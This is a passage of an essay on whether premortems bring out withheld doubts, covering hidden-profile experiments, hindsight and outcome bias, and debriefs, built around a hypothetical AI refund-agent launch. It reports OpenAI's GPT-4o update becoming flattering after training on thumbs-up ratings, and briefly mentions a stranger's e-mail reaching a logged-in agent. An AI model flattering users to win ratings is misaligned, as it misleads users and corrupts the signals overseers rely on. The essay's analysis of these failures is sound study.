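The longer list makes the team more likely to spend its time on the wrong things if all three additions are trivial, and is a small improvement if one of them is serious. Real teams don't pick at random, and a team that could recognise a serious risk on sight would lose nothing from a longer list. But Girotra and colleagues found that groups are poor at picking out their best ideas, so a real team probably does better than chance but still misses some serious risks.

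Asking for a long list of reasons can also mislead, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily reasons for it come to mind. If the product lead insists on a dozen reasons for failure, someone who struggles after the fifth may conclude that the release is fairly safe. Psychologists have seen this happen when they ask people for many reasons why they might be wrong, which is an argument for letting people stop when they run out.

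AI researchers still tend to judge such exercises by the number of risks they produce, as EFCOG did at its nuclear sites. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation (2026)* tested a different method, in which simulated stakeholders suggest risks to a team before it starts. Teams that had this help listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams that started from risks suggested by practitioners. Both groups found 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from less immediate ones, such as effects on society and the environment. The researchers count this as a clear success.

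A longer list with more risks about society may be an improvement for a government department thinking about the next decade. But the teams with the shorter lists did better in one category, privacy and security. The release team's most urgent problem, a stranger's e-mail to a logged-in agent, belongs to that category and would be easy to overlook on a list with five more risks about society.

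## Whether the exercises bring out information only one member holds

The infrastructure engineer knows, without having to imagine a disaster, that the refund agent stays logged in, and isn't afraid to say so. It hasn't come up in the meeting because nobody has had a reason to mention it. Psychologists have studied this kind of silence with hidden-profile experiments since the 1980s, but very few have combined those experiments with anything like a premortem.

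### Three people and ten reasons

In a smaller version of the release meeting, only the infrastructure engineer, the salesperson and the support specialist attend. All three know the same four reasons to release the agent: it passed its safety tests, trial users rated it highly, the launch date is public, and a competitor is about to launch something similar. Each also knows two reasons to delay that the others don't.

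| Member | Reasons to delay that only this member knows |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | The agent stays logged in between tasks. Switching it off takes an hour. |
| Salesperson | The first large customer will connect a public inbox. That customer will let the agent pay refunds without approval. |
| Support specialist | Nobody is on duty at weekends to reverse a payment. Trial users rarely checked what the agent had done. |

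If every reason counts equally, each member sees four reasons to release and two to delay, so each votes to release. Together, the members have four reasons to release and six to delay, so the unanimous vote is wrong.

Talking may not put this right, because a fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. Garold Stasser, the psychologist who devised the hidden profile with William Titus, expressed this as a formula. Suppose each person who knows a fact has the same chance p of mentioning it, whatever the others do. The chance that the group hears a fact known to n of its members is then

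1 − (1 − p)^n,

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n of them leave it out.

If each of three people in a short meeting has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any reason they know, a reason that all three know has a 66 per cent chance of coming up, and a reason that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. If each person's chance of mentioning a reason is 80 per cent, those figures become 99 and 80 per cent.

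| Chance that a person mentions a known fact | Reasons to release the group can expect to hear | Reasons to delay the group can expect to hear | Chance that both the logins and the inbox come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 of 4 | 1.8 of 6 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 of 4 | 4.8 of 6 | 64% |

In the short meeting the discussion favours release, although nobody has hidden anything. It favours delay once p passes about 0.63. Silent listing could plausibly raise p that far, since nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. In this example, a few minutes of writing could therefore reverse the decision without anyone imagining a failure. Listing would help even more with the dangerous combination of a permanent login and a public inbox, which comes up only if one person mentions the login and another mentions the inbox.

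Among other things, the formula ignores that one person's remark can remind another of something. The salesperson's mention of the inbox, for example, might prompt the engineer to bring up the logins. The formula also treats reasons on both sides alike, whereas a premortem asks only for reasons why the plan failed, so the four reasons to release would hardly appear on the whiteboard. That helps in this case, but a team whose unshared facts favoured release would get an equally negative list and might abandon a sound plan.

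### What the experiments found

In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts among the members so that the best candidate looked mediocre to each of them, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate.

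Later experiments mostly had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had full information. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) highlight another result from that meta-analysis in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!*. The proportion of unshared facts a group mentioned was more strongly correlated with decision quality (0.56) than the proportion of its discussion spent on them (0.25). A group seems to gain more from mentioning every fact once than from discussing a few at length, which favours any exercise that ends in a complete list.

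*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, an earlier meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, covered 72 studies and nearly 4,800 groups. It found that groups shared more information when the discussion was structured, when members cooperated and when the task had an answer that could be shown to be correct. They shared less when members differed from one another and when each held different information. Such groups, including a release team drawn from engineering, sales and support, have the most to gain from sharing.

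Telling people who knows what is a simpler remedy than a premortem. Nicholson and colleagues list it among the few measures that have improved both information sharing and the decision. A product lead could do it in one sentence, by saying that each person was invited because they know something the others don't and asking them to start with that.

### Hearing a fact and using it

Many groups would still reach the wrong answer even if members shared everything they knew, because people who have already made a choice tend to judge new information in its favour. Psychologists call this the individual preference effect. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) gave people working alone 45 facts about three candidates for a professorship, to measure the effect without group discussion.

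Some people first read a list that favoured a weaker candidate and stated a preference. They then read two more lists with the rest of the information and chose again. The second time, 25 per cent chose the best candidate, compared with 78 per cent of people who received the same three lists together and made no early choice, and 87 per cent of people who read everything on a single list.

Nobody in this experiment withheld a fact or pressed anyone to agree. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine an unwelcome fact more closely than a welcome one, and so find more wrong with it. A salesperson who has already decided to support release might hear about the persistent logins and immediately think that customers can log out by hand, but would probably not ask how many trial users gave the agent those high ratings.

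The 25 per cent can be turned into a forecast for groups. If three such people have heard every fact and then take a majority vote, at least two of them must be right, which happens in

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16 per cent

of groups. If instead one correct member always persuades the other two, the group succeeds whenever it has such a member, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. So even with perfect pooling and colleagues who always recognise the truth when they hear it, about four groups in ten would choose wrongly.

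Only one of the 15 real groups of three that Faulmüller and colleagues tested found the best candidate. That is close to the forecast for majority voting and far below the forecast for groups that always follow a correct member. The forecasts are rough, because the 25 per cent figure they use comes from 16 people.

The size of the effect is also less settled than these figures suggest. Nicholson (2019) repeated the experiment online for a doctoral thesis, *Moving the Frame Forward*, with 120 people and a different set of candidates. Of those who read one complete list, 84 per cent chose correctly. Of those who made an early choice and then read four separate lists, 24 per cent did. Of those who read the four lists without making an early choice, 32 per cent did, which is not significantly higher. Early choices did make people more likely to end up with the candidate they had started with,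 but most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from having to piece the facts together.

If so, a team can address it, because rearranging facts is easier than changing people's minds. Faulmüller and colleagues cite research in which people solved more hidden profiles when they sorted the facts as they read than when they read them as a discussion transcript. A premortem list usually stays in the order in which people spoke. In the release example, "logins persist" and "public inbox" could be fourteen items apart, and grouping the items by the part of the system they affect would bring them together.

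Groups also tend to do better when members share facts before saying which option they favour. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40 per cent of groups that exchanged facts first found the answer, compared with 7 per cent of those that exchanged preferences first. Most groups start with preferences unless somebody stops them. Of 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues transcribed, 14 began with members asking one another whom they had chosen. By the time of a premortem, the team has a plan and everybody knows which option is the favourite, but the leader can still hold the premortem before asking who is for the plan and who is against it.

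### Keeping a fact back on purpose

The infrastructure engineer leaves out the logins by accident. The salesperson might have a motive for not mentioning the public inbox, such as a commission that depends on the launch. The two omissions look the same to an observer, and a standard hidden-profile experiment can't distinguish them because the participants don't know which of their facts are unshared.

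In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) told participants which facts only they had, so that no one would withhold one by accident. Ninety French students, in groups of three, investigated a road accident with four suspects. The researchers asked half the groups to reach a joint decision and told each member of the other groups to try to be the first to name the culprit.

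Unshared facts made up 65 per cent of the facts mentioned in the cooperating groups and 38 per cent in the competing groups. Both kinds of group mentioned similar amounts of shared information, so the competitors were not simply talking less about everything. All three members found the culprit in 93 per cent of the cooperating groups and 33 per cent of the competing ones. A second experiment with 84 students gave much the same result. Competitors in that experiment trusted one another less, and this mistrust statistically accounted for their withholding of information.

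Some of the difference may be due to time. Competing groups stopped as soon as one member was ready to answer, after about 131 seconds on average, while cooperating groups took 216. Toma and Butera point out that someone in a cooperating group typically proposed the answer just as early. Even so, the others then had almost a minute and a half to add facts that competitors had no chance to mention.

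Competition also affected how people used what they heard. Members of cooperating groups ruled out one of the group's initial suspects about four times per discussion, while competitors did so fewer than two times. When Toma and Butera tested both explanations together, competitors' reluctance to rule out these suspects accounted for their poorer decisions, but the amount of unshared information did not.

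Klein also wants people to compete in a premortem, but they win admiration by revealing problems, whereas the students could win by keeping a clue to themselves. Rivalry in a premortem may therefore do no harm, and may even help, when only admiration is at stake. Admiration is a small reward for a salesperson who could lose a commission by speaking up, so preventing deliberate withholding probably depends more on how the company pays people than on how it runs meetings.

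### A direct test of something like a premortem

Nicholson and colleagues came closest to testing whether a premortem brings out unshared information. In their first study, 224 psychology students in groups of four chose a president for a new campus of their university. The best of the three candidates had eight good points and four bad ones, and the others each had four good and four bad. Everyone in a group knew most of the best candidate's bad points, but most of that candidate's good points were known to only one member each.

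After choosing a candidate, each group did an exercise based on the premortem. The members imagined that they had hired that candidate and that the next twelve months had gone badly. They discussed why, one of them wrote down the reasons, and the group then kept or changed its choice.

Before the exercise, 25 of the 56 groups had chosen the wrong candidate, and 11 of those (44 per cent) switched to the right one. The other 31 had chosen correctly, and 18 of those (58 per cent) switched to a wrong one. The number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. The researchers report no significant change overall, so the net loss of seven groups could be chance. A company that looked only at the 11 groups that improved would wrongly conclude that the exercise had improved decisions overall.

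Hearing that a choice has failed may suggest that it was wrong, especially to students who wonder what the experimenter wants. A group that leaves the best candidate can only do worse, but one that leaves a poor candidate and picks blindly between the other two has an even chance of improving. If the groups that first chose wrongly had switched as often as those that chose correctly, and had picked blindly, about 29 per cent of them would have ended up with the best candidate. In fact 44 per cent did, which suggests that listing reasons led some groups to real information, but with only 25 groups the difference could be due to chance.

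The recordings show how this sometimes happened. In one group, all four members arrived favouring the same weak candidate, and one said he was "100% sure". While explaining the imagined failure, they noticed that their sheets differed. Some learned that their candidate had been seen drinking heavily, and the group switched to the best candidate.

In another group, a student asked where it said that their chosen candidate was harsh and arrogant, and realised that the others had different sheets. "I've just been pretending I can see this stuff!" she said, and a second student admitted doing the same. The group had talked for 23 minutes before discovering this, and it kept its poor candidate even afterwards. Stasser's formula doesn't account for listeners who nod at an unshared fact as if they already knew it. In the release meeting, the salesperson might nod in the same way at the phrase "persistent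 session".

### Adding a control group

The first study could not show whether the groups needed the exercise or just a second look. In the second study, Nicholson and colleagues made the hidden profile harder and added control groups, which did an unrelated word task instead of the exercise. The participants were 300 students in Britain and Portugal, in 75 groups of four. This time, the groups that did the exercise also suggested remedies, such as training for the candidate they had hired.

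The researchers then left out the 16 groups that had chosen correctly at the start. Among the rest, 10 of the 33 exercise groups switched to the best candidate, compared with none of the 26 control groups. Luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Asking people to explain why their own decision failed can evidently move some groups off a wrong answer they would otherwise have kept.

The study is limited evidence for premortems because it doesn't show that imagining a failure was necessary for the improvement. The control groups spent the interval on something else, so they had no occasion to reconsider. A group that had spent the same time discussing the candidates again, or listing their favourite's weaknesses, might have improved as much.

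The study also doesn't show that the exercise brought out unshared information. Members of the exercise groups were not significantly more likely than other participants to say afterwards that they had realised group members held different facts. Perhaps, as Nicholson and colleagues think, members valued the unshared facts more once they had heard them, and the exercise worked mainly by weakening people's initial preferences. Two online studies in Nicholson's thesis fit that explanation. In both, the exercise improved the choices of people who worked alone and already had all the facts.

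Leaving out the groups that were right at the start also removed the kind of group that was harmed in the first study. Only five of the 38 exercise groups had started out favoring the best candidate, too few to show whether the harm had gone away.

The exercise also left out individual writing, a step that matters a good deal for unshared information. The groups talked through the reasons together while one member took notes, so a quiet person's facts could go unmentioned, as they do in ordinary discussion. A full premortem, with silent writing and a turn for everyone, might pool information better, but no one appears to have tried it on a hidden profile.

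### The unpublished tests

The thesis contains further tests, and their results are somewhat less favorable. It counts a group as improved if the group ranked the best candidate higher than before, even if the candidate only moved from third place to second.

| Test | Exercise groups that moved towards the best candidate | Exercise groups that moved away | Control groups that moved towards the best candidate |
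|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and colleagues, first study | 11 of the 25 that began wrong | 18 of the 31 that began right | No control groups |
| Nicholson, second study | 7 of 28 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 27 |
| Nicholson, fourth study | 12 of 35 | Number not given | 2 of 19 |
| Nicholson, fifth study | 7 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 1 of 23 |
| Nicholson and colleagues, second study | 10 of the 33 that began wrong | Groups that began right left out | 0 of 26 |

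Adding up the rows would almost certainly count 45 groups twice. The fifth study in the thesis had 25 groups with a devil's advocate and 45 without. The British part of the second published study also had 45 groups, and both studies report ages from 17 to 54.

In the thesis's second study, as many groups got worse as got better. Nicholson suspected that groups felt obliged to change their minds, and in the fifth study told them explicitly that they didn't have to. Fewer groups moved away from the best candidate after that, though few had initially ranked that candidate first. Anyone who runs a premortem could easily add this instruction.

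The results conflict on whether the exercise makes members more aware that they hold different facts. In the second and fourth studies, members of the exercise groups realised this more often than members of the control groups. In the fifth they did not, perhaps because nearly everyone in every condition noticed. So the exercise may help people discover the difference when the discussion hasn't already revealed it.

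The fifth study is a rare direct comparison of a premortem-like exercise with another form of structured criticism, devil's advocacy. Five of the 25 devil's advocate groups improved, compared with seven of the 22 groups that did the exercise. This difference could easily be chance, so the result is consistent with the view that different forms of structured criticism work about equally well, but the study was too small to rule out a real advantage for either method.

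On a seven-point scale, members rated personal friction almost the same with the exercise (1.81) as with a devil's advocate (1.86), and lower in the control groups (1.43). Only the devil's advocate groups differed significantly from the control groups. These ratings give little support to Nicholson's conclusion that the exercise improves decisions without the friction that devil's advocacy causes.

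### How often the team has to be wrong

Whether such an exercise does more good than harm depends on how often teams are wrong before they start. Let w be the share of teams with the wrong decision, g the share of those that the exercise corrects, and l the share of correct teams that it leads astray. The exercise increases the number of right decisions only if

w × g > (1 − w) × l.

At the rates from the first published study (g = 0.44 and l = 0.58), the exercise would correct more teams than it misled only if more than 57 per cent were wrong to begin with. If a gentler version corrected 30 per cent of the wrong teams and misled 10 per cent of the right ones, that threshold would fall to 25 per cent. The second study found a correction rate of roughly 30 per cent, but the 10 per cent is a guess. Researchers would need to measure it before anyone could recommend the exercise for routine decisions.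 Nicholson and colleagues propose a suitable test, in which every member has facts that point to the right candidate and the researchers count how many groups abandon that candidate after the exercise.

The inequality weights both mistakes equally. If a wrong release would do far more harm than a needless delay, a release team can reasonably accept more false alarms than a hiring panel can. The students also had to answer at once, whereas the infrastructure engineer can spend the next morning checking whether the logins really persist.

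### Thinking about what might have been

Other research suggests that people may not need to imagine their own plan failing. In *From Thinking About What Might Have Been to Sharing What We Know*, Galinsky and Kray gave groups of three MBA students a murder mystery with the clues divided among them. Before discussing it, the groups did a five-minute "team building exercise" about a woman called Sue at a rock concert.

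In one version, Sue moves to a better seat just before the organisers award a prize to whoever is in her old one. In the other, she stays in her seat and someone else wins. Groups that read the first version wrote down thoughts about how she could have won. Of the groups that read about this near miss, 66 per cent named the murderer, compared with 23 per cent of the others. The near-miss groups also discussed more of the six unshared clues, 4.1 on average against 3.2.

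Galinsky and Kray think that thinking about what might have been puts people in a counterfactual mind-set, in which they keep noticing that things could be otherwise, even when they move on to the next problem. In a second experiment, a story about something worse that nearly happened also worked. If they are right, a premortem's effect doesn't depend on imagining the future or the plan's failure, and a story about a concert might produce some of the same effect.

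That is a large effect for such a small cause, and it comes from only 28 groups in the first experiment. The count of clues is also questionable, because a clue counted only if all three members later remembered discussing it. Groups that had solved the mystery would remember the decisive clues better, so solving it may have raised the count, although discussing more clues may also have helped groups solve it.

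In an experiment published the year before, Kray and Galinsky used a task modelled on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which took off in freezing weather and broke apart. A motor-racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day after a series of engine failures. The team's data cover only the races in which the engine failed, and they show no clear link with temperature. The link appears once somebody asks for data on the races without engine failures. Groups in a counterfactual mind-set were more likely to ask for those data and to decide correctly.

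No member has the missing races, so finding them is different from pooling clues that members already hold. The release team would face the same problem if it studied only the refunds that had gone wrong in testing. A premortem might prompt someone to ask for the other refunds, but it might equally keep everyone focused on the failures.

Later work has made the counterfactual results look less dependable. Ditrich, Landkammer and Sassenberg reported in 2019 that a counterfactual mind-set can make both communication and decisions more biased in some social situations. Their paper's title begins with an example, "What if my colleague was wrong and I was right?", and somebody busy with that thought is unlikely to listen better. According to Nicholson and colleagues, the effect of this mind-set seems to depend on details such as whether people think about a missing action or a mistaken one, and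 whether they do so alone or as a group. The 2019 study was rather small, with about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect it tested for, so it raises a doubt about the earlier experiments without overturning them.

In a premortem, people at least imagine problems with the plan rather than their colleagues' mistakes. But "why did the release fail?" can easily turn into "whose fault was it?", which is the kind of thinking Ditrich and colleagues warn about.

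### When some of the members are language models

More and more teams include AI agents that hold information other members lack. A coding agent may have written the script that wiped everything between the refund agent's tests, and perhaps only the coding agent's working notes record what the script does. An agent has no commission or annual review to protect, so one might expect groups of agents to pool information better than people do.

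Tests published since 2025 suggest that groups of language models often fail to pool information divided among their members. Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models, with some tasks adapted from experiments on people. The expanded version has 65 tasks, and the researchers ran it on 15 models. A single model with all the facts solved about 81 per cent of the tasks. When the researchers divided the same facts among several copies of a model and let the copies confer, the groups solved about 30 per cent.

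The models settled too early on the information they all had, and they rarely asked each other for information that nobody had mentioned yet. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested and may score higher, but a company can't assume so from how well each one solves problems alone.

These groups failed even though their members had no boss to fear, so making it safe to speak would not have been enough. A team that includes agents can address part of the problem. Before the meeting, someone can instruct each agent to list every fact it has about the release, including those that seem too ordinary to mention, and put those lists beside the ones that people write. In Stasser's terms, this raises p for the agents to nearly 1, but it doesn't bring out facts that the engineer and the salesperson know but haven't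 written down.

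## Whether looking back hides what looking forward reveals

Many teams already meet after a project to discuss what went wrong, but advocates of the premortem tend to think people are less candid in those meetings than in a premortem. Klein calls the premortem "the hypothetical opposite of a postmortem" and says it improves a project's chances by making it safe for knowledgeable people who are worried to speak up. Terzakis, in *Retrospectives*, complains that traditional project postmortems often feel unsafe to participants, that lessons learned soon become "lessons forgotten", and that the meeting comes too late to help the project under review.

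This complaint combines several problems. People who know how a project ended tend to think the outcome was predictable, and they judge the decision by its result. They also fear blame, and by the time they meet, it may be too late to change the plan. Only fear of blame would directly make someone keep a doubt quiet, and a company can reduce that fear without giving up reviews.

### Knowing how it ended

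Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. They estimated the probability of four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

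In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people who had read only the passage. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The rise for a British victory was larger, from 34 to 57 per cent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the rise was still 9.2 points.

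Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who did not know the outcome rated it 4.3. After an incident with the refund agent, reviewers would probably see the sudden jump in safety scores as an obvious warning and forget a dozen other oddities that came to nothing.

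Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 success with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, which describe their results in nearly the same words and may share a dataset. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. Blank and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Rubin quotes, think researchers have overestimated how general the bias is. Fischhoff's own survey, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), says researchers have found it in many kinds of experiments and real settings.

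Even at full strength, hindsight bias would hide surprise more than dissent. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When people believed an event had occurred, they later remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. If the refund agent fails, several of the six people at the release meeting may sincerely remember having doubts. The review would then contain plenty of dissent, but nobody could tell which doubts people had actually held before the release.

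The bias could still silence people indirectly, because if a failure looks obvious afterwards, whoever missed it looks incompetent and has a reason to say little. A commentary printed with the reprint quotes Woods and colleagues' warning that knowing the outcome "makes the correct choice seem crystal clear" and trivialises the situation people faced.

A premortem may not be free of this bias. Most of Fischhoff's informed students were assessing outcomes that had never happened, much as a premortem team explains a failure that hasn't happened. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome gave more reasons for their estimates than students who didn't, and Fischhoff suggests that knowing the outcome helps people see where to look. Mitchell and colleagues later reported a very similar benefit for prospective hindsight. The extra reasons in a premortem and the false clarity of a postmortem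 may therefore have the same cause, though a premortem team knows that its failure is invented.

### Judging a decision by its result

A 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation adds 3.8 years on average (0.92 × 15 − 10), so it is a reasonable choice whether or not he survives. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students cases like this one and varied only how they ended. In the first of their five studies, almost half the students rated the same decision as better when the patient did well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the physician had. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that study with 692 people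 and found the same bias.

This makes a review harder, because a manager who approved a sensible release that went wrong can expect unfair criticism and may keep quiet about risks the team knew it was taking. Success also distorts judgement. If the refund agent runs for a month without trouble, an engineer who had warned about the leaked test data will look like an alarmist, even if the data did leak and the company was lucky. That engineer may well say less next time, and because nothing went wrong, the company probably won't hold a review to find out whether the warning was right.

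A premortem protects people from being judged by the result, but only until the result is known. The whiteboard list then shows who raised the persistent logins and, if someone took notes, who dismissed them. If managers use the list to assign blame, people will write less at the next premortem.

### Taking the blame out

Software companies try to deal with this through blameless postmortems. The reviewers assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. In a blameless report on the refund agent, they would write that a script logged the agent out after every test, so no test could reveal the danger of a permanent login, rather than that the evaluation team forgot to check. The company gives up the chance to punish someone in the hope that the people who know what happened will explain it.

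Near-miss reporting applies the same bargain to events that could have caused harm but didn't. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. In their paper on software projects, Collier, DeMarco and Fearey mention the designer Don Norman's proposal for a similar national collection of postmortems.

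The most striking evidence that such a bargain raises reporting comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law protected people in aviation who reported their own errors. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports the year before and more than 900 in the first year of the new system. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so a before-and-after count can't show how much of the rise came from reduced fear of punishment. The count also doesn't show how many of the new reports were important.

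The evidence for blameless postmortems in companies is mostly testimony from companies that use them. No published trial seems to have compared what people disclose in blameless and ordinary reviews. A promise not to punish also works only if people believe it, and in Edmondson's hospital study, nurses believed it on only some teams.

Advocates of the premortem assume that talking about the future is safer than talking about the past. Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling upcoming projects*, argue that it is, because criticism of past behaviour threatens people's self-image and makes them defensive. They tested an "event preview", in which a team spends five to seven minutes discussing what it expects, what it wants to achieve, what could help or hinder, and what to do. Unlike a premortem, it doesn't assume failure. In an experiment with 119 teams of three, teams that held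 a preview solved an average of 9.2 of 20 puzzles, compared with 8.0 for teams that didn't, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

Members of the preview teams also rated their communication as more open than the other teams did (4.56 versus 4.41 on a five-point scale). The paper reports an effect of 0.57 standard deviations, but its significance test implies 0.39, and the larger figure seems to come from a misprinted standard deviation. The other teams held no discussion beforehand, so the experiment can't show that looking forward is safer than looking back. Schollaert and colleagues suggest that teams do both.

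### The record of debriefs

Retrospective reviews have been tested in far more experiments than premortems. Most of those experiments studied debriefs, also called after-action reviews, which the US Army developed for training. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies, participants typically discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve.

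Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that people and teams who held debriefs outperformed those who didn't by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average debrief took 18 minutes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training success.

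Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as a 25 per cent improvement in performance. That figure matches a change in rank, not a 25 per cent increase in the work a team gets done. An effect of 0.67 would move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 75th among teams that held no debrief.

Only six of the 46 samples came from real work rather than simulations, although the effect in those six was similar (0.56). Many of the studies also didn't assign people to debriefs at random. The two meta-analyses differ on how best to run a debrief. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data, debriefs with an impartial facilitator had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but the lower figure comes from two samples. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own reviews. They also found that objective records such as video helped, while Tannenbaum and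 Cerasoli found no clear benefit from them.

A bigger difficulty for this question is that the studies mostly measure whether people do a similar task better next time. A crew that debriefs after a simulated emergency may learn to divide up its work without anyone admitting doubts about the captain. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also counted a review as a debrief only if it was meant for learning rather than punishment. Their results therefore show that such reviews can work, but not how much of the benefit comes from leaving out blame, or how candid people are in a review led by an angry executive.

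A team that finds the causes of a problem may not act on them, whether it looks back or forward. In *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care*, experts who debriefed after a game usually identified the reasons for good and poor teamwork but rarely agreed on anything concrete for the next round. Premortem teams can have the same trouble. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, the teams listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned overly complex games, yet few teams simplified their designs.

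### Too late for which project?

A postmortem comes too late to save the project it examines. For a bridge or a space probe, that is a decisive reason to hold a premortem as well. But an AI developer that keeps updating one product can review each release before the next. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year or so after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks.

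Near misses narrow the gap further. Suppose two copies of the refund agent had sent a payment back and forth six times before a clerk stopped them. Nobody would have lost much, and a report that week could have prevented the loop of several hundred refunds. The release team would have learned something from it that a premortem might never have found. Looking back is too late mainly when the first visible failure is already a disaster.

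### A doubt the company had heard

OpenAI's review of its withdrawn GPT-4o update is a useful test because it describes what people thought before the release. OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, as well as safety tests, which could block a launch and dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It also had a small number of users try the update, to compare it with the existing model. Experienced staff talked to the model too, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that might not show up in the numbers.

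These testers felt that something was off, and some were concerned about the model's tone and style. No test in the launch process measured flattery. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the process. Before launching, the company considered whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the account the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers' vibe checks.

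The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The user trials relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would score well on those ratings, so the trials could not settle the testers' worry about its tone.

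After the review, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the user trials look good;
- add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback;
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Looking back did not hide dissent in this case, since the company published a doubt that outsiders would probably never have heard of otherwise, and admitted that it was wrong to overrule it. But the company had heard that doubt before the launch, so the case is no evidence that a review can bring out a withheld concern. If someone at OpenAI noticed the flattery and said nothing, they may have stayed silent during the review too, and the published account would look the same.

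The account also contains a judgement that hindsight could easily distort. "Looking back," OpenAI writes, the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". To decide how much weight such impressions deserve, the company would need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about eight in ten of the bad updates and three in ten of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so only 23 per cent of the updates that worried them would be bad. A company that reviewed only its failures would see that testers had been uneasy about eight in ten of them, and might start to block almost any update that someone disliked.

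OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a 23 per cent chance of a bad update might justify a delay. The 23 per cent figure is invented, but a company could collect real data by recording its testers' impressions before every launch, including launches that turn out to be uneventful.

### Using each to improve the other

No published study seems to have compared a premortem and a postmortem on the same teams or projects. The claim that premortems release dissent that postmortems suppress therefore rests on indirect evidence, from experiments that used different people, tasks and measures. Game developers would be good subjects for a direct test, because they often publish their postmortems. Washburn, Sathiyanarayanan and colleagues (2016), in *What Went Right and What Went Wrong*, analysed 155 of them. Researchers could follow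 teams like those of Roose and colleagues to the end of their projects and compare the problems listed in the premortem with those listed in the postmortem. If a worry from the premortem came true but was missing from the postmortem, that would be direct evidence that looking back hides something.

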